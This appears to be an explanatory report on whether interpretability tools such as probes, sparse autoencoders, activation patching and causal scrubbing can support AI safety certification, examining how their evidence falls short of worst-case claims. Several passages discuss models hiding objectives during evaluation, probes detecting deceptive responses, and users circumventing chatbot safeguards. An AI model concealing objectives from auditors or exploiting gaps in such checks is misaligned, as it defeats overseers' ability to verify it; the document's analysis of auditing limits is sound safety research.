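# Whether interpretability tools can support safety certification of AI systems

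## What a safety certificate claims and what interpretability tools produce

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. Its most active branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the mechanisms by which a network turns an input into an output. Developers design the training process but do not specify these mechanisms in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand how the resulting network works.

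Safety certification comes from older fields of engineering: aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems with comparable stakes should meet standards at least as strict, and that experimental tests alone cannot supply the evidence. Interpretability is an obvious candidate to supply the rest, but its explanations usually come from experiments on a sample of inputs, while a certificate covers a whole range of inputs and has to stay true for as long as it is in force.

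### What a certifier asserts

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines certification as third-party attestation. An attestation is a statement, issued after a review of the evidence, that a product, process or system fulfils specified requirements. Its scope is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. A safety certificate for an AI system is therefore a third party's statement, based on reviewed evidence, that the system has a stated safety property under stated conditions.

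A third-party reviewer must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. In the standard, a provider's statement about its own product is a "declaration", so a laboratory that inspects its own model with its own interpretability tools and finds it safe has made a declaration, however good the science. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades evidence by how independent its producer is of the system's builders, but notes that independent evidence can still be wrong.

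Reviewers normally work from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the claims in a safety case hold only under stated conditions. One example is that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". A weaker, "marginal" claim would be that the system is at least as safe as its previous version on relevant benchmarks. Aviation and car engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats that domain as the limit within which anyone can argue that the system is safe to use, and as something to monitor once the system is running.

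The scope and duration of certification also matter for interpretability. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) calls for certifiers to evaluate deployed systems and not just models, whereas interpretability tools examine only the model. Certificates also lapse, and ISO/IEC provides for surveillance, which means repeating the assessment to keep the certificate valid, and for withdrawal when the requirements are no longer met.

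### The ladder of claims

The requirement that a language model must not give instructions for growing a pathogen could be read as at least five claims of very different strength. Here f is the model, x is an input, and safe(f, x) means "the model's answer to x contains no such instructions".

| Rung | Claim | In the pathogen example |
|---|---|---|
| Single input | safe(f, x) for one given x | The model refuses one particular request |
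| Average case | For x drawn from a distribution D, the probability that safe(f, x) fails is at most ε | At most 1 in 1,000 requests like those in the test gets instructions |
| Set-wide | safe(f, x) for every x in a stated set S | None of 500 known requests gets instructions, whatever 20 tokens of text follow it |
| Universal | safe(f, x) for every possible x | No prompt of any kind gets instructions |
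| Persistent | One of the claims above also holds for every model in a stated class of changes to f | The claim survives a customer's further training of the model |

Set-wide and universal claims are worst-case claims, so one bad input refutes them. An average-case claim can hold despite bad inputs, as long as they are rare under D. It also doesn't establish what happens on any particular input, so the second rung does not strictly contain the first. Persistence is a separate dimension, because a developer could show that an average-case claim still holds after retraining without having any worst-case claim.

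Plain testing can bound a system's average failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough trials to push that probability below 0.05. *R-BED* gives 29 failure-free trials for a threshold of 0.10 and 2,995 for a threshold of 0.001. A threshold of one in a million takes about three million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. At 95% confidence, the bound is closer to three in a million.

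All this assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the car's figure might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous vehicles. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because people who want the pathogen instructions choose their prompts to get them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

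A tester also cannot establish the worst case by running more tests, because there are too many prompts to try. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the set in the table, 500 requests with any 20 tokens appended, contains about 5 × 10⁹⁶ prompts. A claim about the whole set therefore needs a proof or another argument that covers untested cases. In this field, a "guarantee" is a claim that someone has proved either for every case in a stated set or with a stated probability under stated assumptions.

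### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to produce such a proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the verifier's task as showing that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a set D, where the output is set up so that a non-negative value means the property holds. The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "true". It is complete if it settles every case. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a complete verifier never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adds that it must finish in finite time with a proof or a counterexample.

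A method can easily have one of these two properties without the other. Suppose a program searches for a bad input and answers "true" if it finds none. Szász and colleagues point out that this method is complete, because the search will find no bad input if none exists, but not sound. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into unsafe output, works the same way if someone treats a clean result as "safe". A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless.

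Practical sound verifiers compute bounds that enclose every output the network could give. Loose bounds make these verifiers incomplete, meaning that they can fail to prove a property that holds. For example, suppose x ranges from 0 to 1 and the network computes x − x. A verifier that bounds each term separately concludes that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though the output is always 0. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formally checked explanations, calls this the "don't know" state. For certification, unsoundness is worse than incompleteness because it can lead to certifying an unsafe system, rather than withholding a certificate from a safe one.

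Soundness also depends on what the proof is about. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers can fail for the program that runs. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. Level 5 is white-box fuzzing, an automated search for failures that also uses the system's internal states. They place a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9 and think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Interpretability tools would fit most naturally at level 5 when used to direct a search for failures.

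### What the tools take in and put out

Tests take fewer resources than interpretability and already measure average-case behaviour. The argument for interpretability is that tests cannot detect some properties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides an objective during evaluation produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They accept that behavioural tests can show bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but not the absence of deception or hidden objectives. They also hold that interpretability is not yet mature enough to show that absence by itself.

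Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. This vector is the starting value of a running total, called the residual stream, at that token's position. Each layer of the network reads from the stream and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations.

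**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "asks about pathogens" or "does not", from a model's activations on labelled inputs. It outputs a score for each new input. The usual version is linear, computing the score as w·a + b for an activation a and comparing it with a threshold. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can only find concepts its builders thought to label, and that it detects correlation, so a successful probe may read information that the model never uses.

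**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) traces the method to the superposition hypothesis, which researchers first confirmed in a toy network and then scaled up. The hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that each concept is rarely active. An SAE tries to separate these concepts. It takes in an activation a, computes a much longer vector z = ReLU(Wa + b) with few nonzero entries, and rebuilds the activation as â = Vz + c. A common training objective is to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many entries. Each entry of z is a "feature", which a person or another model names by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

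An SAE's reconstruction of a model's activations is far from exact. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, its prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An explanation based on the SAE therefore leaves out part of the model's computation.

**Transcoders.** A transcoder is sparse like an SAE, but it uses the activations at one layer to predict those of the next. It can therefore replace a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE only re-describes the activations at one layer. Both are replacement networks, meaning interpretable substitutes for part of the model, and both raise the concern that the substitute may differ from the original.

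**Circuit discovery** starts with a task, a dataset on which the model performs it, and a view of the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or SAE features. The researcher intervenes on nodes and connections, typically by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, and keeps those that change the result. The output is a subgraph, called the circuit, with a description of what each part does. Researchers then check the circuit for faithfulness (how closely it approximates the full model's behaviour), minimality (whether it includes unnecessary nodes) and completeness (whether it leaves out nodes that matter). Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier.

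### The pathogen example, tool by tool

Before anyone uses a tool, someone has to write the specification, a precise statement of the property and the inputs it covers. "Instructions for growing a pathogen" is not a mathematical predicate. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world and people dispute the edge cases. They list a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens as an easier case. A language model's developer would probably resort to a judge, a second model that labels each answer, and the claim would become "the judge flags no answer". Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 and put natural language read by a black-box AI system at level 2.

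Suppose the judge is acceptable. The tools then yield the following, with no further work on their outputs.

| Tool | Result in the example | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Share of pathogen requests detected in a test set | Average case, for detection only |
| SAE | List of features active on one request, perhaps including "refusal" | Single input |
| Transcoder | Features at one step that lead to features at the next, on one request | Single input, for the substitute |
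| Circuit discovery | Components that produce refusal across a dataset | Average case |

The probe has the best numbers. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. A similar figure for pathogen requests would still measure how well the probe detects them, not how the model responds. To turn it into a safety claim, the developer must add a rule, such as withholding the answer whenever the probe's score passes a threshold, and then measure how often the probe misses a request and the model gives a real answer.

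Even for a single input, an SAE's result depends on whether the SAE has the right feature. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs trained on general text that mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. So if no "pathogen" feature activates on a suspicious prompt, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. The concept may be in the reconstruction error, or spread over many features with innocuous names. A transcoder's account of the same prompt is further limited because it describes the substitute, so it applies to the model only as far as the two agree.

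The circuit result is the most problematic of the four. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that a circuit can approximate the model well on average over a dataset but poorly on any individual input. An auditor could therefore have a refusal circuit that looks faithful and still be unable to say that it explains why the model refused a particular request.

None of these outputs is set-wide, let alone universal or persistent. They can be more useful for refuting claims, because a single confirmed failure refutes every worst-case claim about a set that contains it. If an SAE feature or a circuit leads an auditor to one prompt that extracts the instructions, the set-wide claim is false, however unreliable the tool is.

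To support a worst-case claim, the explanation would have to hold across the whole set, and this would have to be certified separately from the model's behaviour. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), methods for certifying explanations barely exist, while methods for certifying predictions are mature. Greenspan and colleagues likewise list guarantees, "or at least diagnostics", among the aims of a research agenda. Sharkey and colleagues think formal verification might require understanding the model over its entire distribution of tasks, whereas understanding it over a narrow part of that distribution could be enough to monitor for one kind of behaviour.

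## Why a causal experiment does not prove a claim about all inputs

Circuit discovery relies on causal experiments, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the output. To rely on the result, a certifier also needs to know that the finding holds for untested inputs and that no other route through the network produces the same behaviour.

### Patching and ablation

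*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

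That result concerns one pair of prompts, one component and one swap. Researchers usually repeat the experiment over many pairs and report an average, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out in full. Let g measure the behaviour, for example as the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong answer. The recovery on one pair is

Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

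where "clean" is the run that supplies the activation and "corrupted" is the run that receives it. A value of 0 means that the patch restored none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it restored all of it. The published figure is the average of Δ over inputs from a distribution D and interventions from a distribution Π, and the researcher chooses both.

Much of this work uses GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For a circuit of 13 attention heads, Asiaee measured a mean recovery of 0.972. This result applies only to the average over sentences of that form, in a network that an experimenter is intervening on.

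The choice of Π can decide whether an explanation passes. Asiaee also took a network that recognises handwritten digits, kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and checked how often the reduced and full networks agreed after matching swaps of internal values. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, the same reduced network agreed only 69% of the time.

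Ablation removes a component's contribution. Researchers replace its activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input chosen at random (resampling). Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling because the claim under test is normally that a component carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without it. Setting the activation to zero tests a slightly different model, often in a state that doesn't occur in normal operation.

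### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research wanted a single number to rate a whole explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of simple steps and specifies which part of the network carries out each one. In a single run, a program then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

Suppose the explanation is that unit A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so A's activation on one should work equally well for the other. The program works back from the output. For each part that is important according to the explanation, it picks a random input that gives the same result at the relevant step and uses that input's activation. For the unimportant parts, it uses activations from any random input. If the average performance over the dataset stays the same, the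 explanation passes.

Few explanations fully account for a model's performance when tested. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. In this test, 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. Two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and the full, more specific version recovered 72%. For induction, where a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, the standard explanation recovered 35%, and several additions raised this to 86%.

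A high causal scrubbing score would not prove that an explanation is correct. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the method cannot tell which one the model uses. Redwood Research also warns that the test may not reject a hypothesis that is "importantly false or incomplete". For example, a model may use a rule of thumb and have other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. An explanation that leaves out the suppression can score higher than it should on data where the rule works. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that it mainly produced negative results, and that these led Redwood to drop interpretability work within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model.

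### Causal abstraction and its score

Causal abstraction is the theory behind many of these tests, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give its general form. It compares the network with a simple algorithm, such as "find the repeated name and output the other one". The researcher matches each variable of the algorithm to some activations in the network and then runs an interchange intervention:

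1. Choose a base input, a source input and a variable.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, but give the matching activations their values on the source input.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions on which the outputs agree. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100% means that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and anything lower means that it is an approximate one. But this holds only if IIA is measured over every possible intervention, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate it on random inputs because there are too many interventions to try. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*,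 Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) claim only that an algorithm with 100% IIA explains the network faithfully "under the set of interventions we perform". They also call 100% uncommon in practice and cite values of around 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca.

With their quantifiers written in, the results look like this.

| Experiment | Typical result | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
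| One patch | "Rome" becomes "Paris" | For this pair of prompts and this component, the swap changes the answer |
| Patching over a dataset | Mean recovery of 0.972 | On average over x from D and interventions from Π, the patch restores this much of the behaviour |
| Causal scrubbing | 72% recovered | On average over x from D and the swaps that the explanation allows, this much of the model's performance remains |
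| IIA | 85% | For this share of the sampled bases, sources and variables, algorithm and network agree |
| Needed for a set-wide certificate | None of the above | For every x in S, the model does what the explanation predicts, and nothing outside the explanation produces the behaviour |

### Coverage

Suppose a researcher draws 3,000 inputs independently from those the model receives in use, and the explanation correctly predicts the model's answer each time. By the same calculation as for plain testing, the researcher can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. At 10 million queries a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 failures a day. Most of those answers might be harmless, but the explanation is no evidence that they are. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

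The 3,000 tests don't bound the failure rate on inputs that an adversary chooses. An attacker who finds one prompt among the 0.1% can send it repeatedly, and the tests don't measure how hard such a prompt is to find. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that found inputs on which well-known published circuits diverge from the full model.

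Actual experiments also use samples smaller than 3,000. Geng and colleagues evaluated their circuits on 100 held-out prompts per task, and even a perfect score on 100 independent prompts only puts an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

An explanation can fail on inputs outside the data it was tested on, even when no attacker chose those inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the models as interpretability researchers often do, by reducing the vectors that control attention to a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters. On bracket patterns from the training data, a version that kept only four dimensions of these vectors made nearly the same predictions as the original.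 On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

A certifier can't correct for this by assuming that the simplified model performs worse than the original. Friedman and colleagues also replaced the model's attention with a simpler rule that uses only the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so testing it alone would have missed some of the original's mistakes.

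Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but no less well on more deeply nested Java. The worst case was an attention head involved in repeating earlier words. Simplifying it left 75% agreement with the original model on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages. These were small models, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gap.

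### Exclusivity

Suppose that part of a network computes output = max(a, b), where a and b come from two components, and that on some input a = b = 1. If a researcher sets a to 0, the output is still max(0, 1) = 1, so a seems not to matter. The same happens with b. The output changes only if the researcher sets both to 0. Either component alone is enough to produce the output, so testing them one at a time misses both.

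The opposite mistake is more dangerous for a certificate. Let an output of 1 mean that the model gives instructions for growing a pathogen, and suppose b = 0 on all the test prompts. Removing a then stops the behaviour every time, so the developer concludes that a is the pathogen circuit and deletes it. But the model still gives the instructions on a prompt where b = 1. The experiments were correct, but they showed only that a was necessary on the test prompts.

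The developer would have to remove components in combination to rule out every other route by experiment. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, and removing the same subset can have different effects on different inputs.

Language models contain such alternatives, and some are harder to find than b, because b is active all along. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect to compensate. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup heads" that behave similarly. Makelov and colleagues note that backups can cause false negatives in patching, since the removed component may matter a good deal in the normal run.

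This self-repair is also irregular. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that its size varies a lot between tokens, even for a single head, and that averaging over the data hides much of this variation. For at least one head with a significant direct effect, the change in output after ablation was not clearly related to the size of that effect, possibly because other components repaired nearly all of it. In other cases, the model did better without the head. A developer therefore can't measure self-repair once and subtract it from later results.

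Causal scrubbing helps here because it replaces all the supposedly unimportant parts together. In the max example, suppose half the inputs in the dataset have a = b = 0 and half have a = b = 1. To test the claim that only a matters, causal scrubbing replaces b with random values from the dataset. The output is then wrong whenever a is 0 and b becomes 1, which is a quarter of the time, so the claim fails. But if every input in the dataset has a = b = 1, the random values are also all 1, and even the claim that neither component matters would pass. The test can therefore detect other routes only if the data varies enough to reveal them, which brings back the coverage problem.

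In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned exclusivity into a statistical criterion called localisation, and tested six published circuits against it and two other criteria. Such tests make the evidence more precise, but their conclusions still rest on a sample, and other circuits might pass the same tests.

### When the intervention creates the route

An intervention can also produce the expected effect by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023 for subspace patching, which replaces only an activation's component along one direction. If v is a unit vector in that direction, and p_A and p_B are the activations' components along v on inputs A and B, the patch adds (p_A − p_B)v to the activation on B.

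Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, which reaches it through h₃. h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is 0 in every normal run. Suppose we run the model on x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ instead would also have given 5. A researcher could easily conclude that the model stores x along the patched direction, even though the output changed because of h₂, which is never active in a normal run.

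Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They looked for the signal the model uses to track whether the repeated name came first or second, in an MLP layer that earlier researchers thought played little part in the task. They used gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, and found a direction that seemed to carry the signal. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value of 100% means the preference disappeared on average, and a negative value means it grew.

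| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction they found in it | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

One direction inside the layer had a large effect, even though the whole layer had none. Most of that effect vanished when the direction lost its disconnected part. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues think it genuinely represents the signal.

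Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. In the toy network, they also ran the proposed check on h₃, which everyone agrees is genuine, and h₃ kept only 20% of its effect, so a good explanation can fail the check. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction depends on the choice of axes in the toy network, but argue that this objection does not apply to real transformers, where a change of axes would have to mix different components.

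A certifier doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that a patch can change the output through parts of the network that had no effect in the normal run. A successful experiment is therefore not enough to show which mechanism the model uses when nobody intervenes.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Automatic circuit discovery relies on a faithfulness score to pick the best circuit. Geng and colleagues tested whether the score does this on 14 tasks. Four involve ordinary language models with previously published circuits, and the other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly artificial transformers whose mechanisms are known.

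In each task, the experiment compared circuits of equal size. Each circuit's score measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's when the signals outside the circuit were replaced. A later check on new prompts counted, in most tasks, how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model. A "misranking" is a pair in which the circuit with the better score does worse on this check.

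The score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from four discovery methods on the language-model tasks when the replacement signals came from other prompts. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points. Some disagreement is also natural, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer.

Replacing the outside signals with zeros produced worse rankings. On a task about comparing years, where the researchers made the candidates by editing the published circuit, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of about 25 points. On one InterpBench task, it ranked the wrong candidate higher in 71.7% of comparisons with the known mechanism, with an average loss of 61 points. A search guided by such a score could find the true mechanism and discard it.

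Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement itself, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not get in the full model. They restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent misrankings, and the better circuit then got the better score in 96 of them. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, so this doesn't show that an arbitrary restoration would work, but they confirmed each success on new prompts.

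The study compares behaviour, but a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism. A published circuit is not necessarily a reliable standard either. The one for completing Python documentation matched the model on only 34% of the new answers.

### Faults that behaviour hides

Causal experiments are still much better evidence than correlation. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, h₁ always equals the input, so a probe could read the input from it perfectly. Patching h₁ alone shows that the output doesn't depend on h₁.

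Interchange interventions can also find faults that behavioural tests miss. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs. It gives the right answer on all four possible inputs, so no behavioural test could find a fault. The algorithm the network is supposed to follow has two internal variables. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and intervening on each variable for each pair gives 32 interchange interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 26/32, or 81.25%. After further training, a version with the same behaviour reached 100%.

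Those 32 interventions are the only ones possible for this network and this matching of variables, so running them all amounts to a proof. An auditor of a language model can only test a sample. Still, one failed intervention refutes the claim that the model exactly implements a given algorithm in a given place. That could be useful against the hidden objectives that worry Seth and Sankarapu, since two models with identical test results may respond differently to the same swap. The auditor would first need a good guess about the algorithm and where to look for it, and would have to check that the swap had not put the model into a state that no input produces.

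## Whether two analysts would find the same explanation

If an auditor guesses which algorithm a network uses and the network passes the test for it, a different guess might also have passed. This matters for certification because the natural way to check a laboratory's explanation is to ask a second analyst to look for one. If the second analyst finds a different explanation and both pass every test, the reviewer has no grounds for choosing between them.

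### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values can fit the data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, applies this idea to mechanistic explanations. An explanation of a behaviour is identifiable under a given set of tests if no other explanation passes them. Two explanations differ if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

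They trained networks small enough for a program to list the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search covered both circuit discovery and causal abstraction.

| What the search counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Valid interpretations of each circuit, on average | 536 |
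| Algorithms with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, out of two tried | 2 |
| Ways of fitting those two algorithms to the network | 159 |

A single unit shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs a and b, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who treats any value above 0.5 as "true" will conclude that the unit computes "a or b", while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "a and b". Either choice limits how the later units can be interpreted, but hundreds of complete interpretations of the XOR network were still possible.

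As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

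A certifier may not need a unique explanation, just as a theorem needs only one proof even if it has ten. If someone could use one of the 85 circuits to prove that a safety property holds for every input in a set, the existence of the other 84 would not invalidate the proof. Méloux and colleagues also allow for a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic entities but make identical predictions.

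But rival explanations of a language model can make different predictions. The XOR network has only four inputs, so explanations that match it on all four always make the same predictions. Two explanations of why a chatbot refuses pathogen requests could match it on every test prompt and still predict different responses to the next one. An auditor looking for a hidden objective might also search different layers depending on which explanation they used. So uniqueness matters more for an explanation that an analyst has tested on a sample and wants to use beyond it than for a proof that covers the whole set of inputs.

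### Groups of neurons in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but a program can test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families.

The main experiment used two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then answered "Simba". Across three models, this kind of swap made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, compared with none for the same swap on 12 random neurons.

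By the standards of the field, that is good evidence that the 12 neurons matter, but a smaller group was usually enough. In the Lion King example, four were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 Qwen3-1.7B cases where the full group worked, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Two analysts could therefore each report a set of neurons that controls the answer without naming any of the same neurons.

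Separate subsets of this kind were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a small margin between the two answers and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is only suggestive.

In another of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model seems to rely on them as a constant signal. An analyst who had only set them to zero could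 easily have concluded that they hold the model's knowledge of capitals. This supports Redwood Research's preference for resampling activations over setting them to zero.

The experiments are small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model. The subsets also come from 12 neurons that Yavuz picked for their large effects, so a subset that is minimal among those 12 may not be minimal in the whole model. The restriction to 12 neurons doesn't weaken the finding that several subsets are sufficient, because including other neurons could only add more sufficient subsets.

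### When analysts choose different settings

An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose a discovery method, a way of replacing activations, a metric and several other settings, and published work supports more than one option for each. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the conclusion depends on these choices, and registered the plan and the pass marks before the main run.

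The study used GPT-2 Small and the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. It varied seven settings, with every option taken from a published implementation, for a total of 18,480 combinations. An error in the software library crashed one of the seven discovery methods on every attempt, so only 15,840 combinations ran. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the size rule. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

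A fixed program, and not a language model, turned each circuit into the kind of statement that a provider might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement named the part of the model where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations give different statements:

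F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of combinations that produced a claim, and n_c is the number that produced claim c. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of combinations. The second most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. These two claims contradict each other, although they describe the same behaviour of the same model.

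A standards body might respond by prescribing one of the settings. Mahale calculated what that would achieve.

| Setting that every analyst shares | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Way of replacing activations | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of the replacement inputs | 70.9% |
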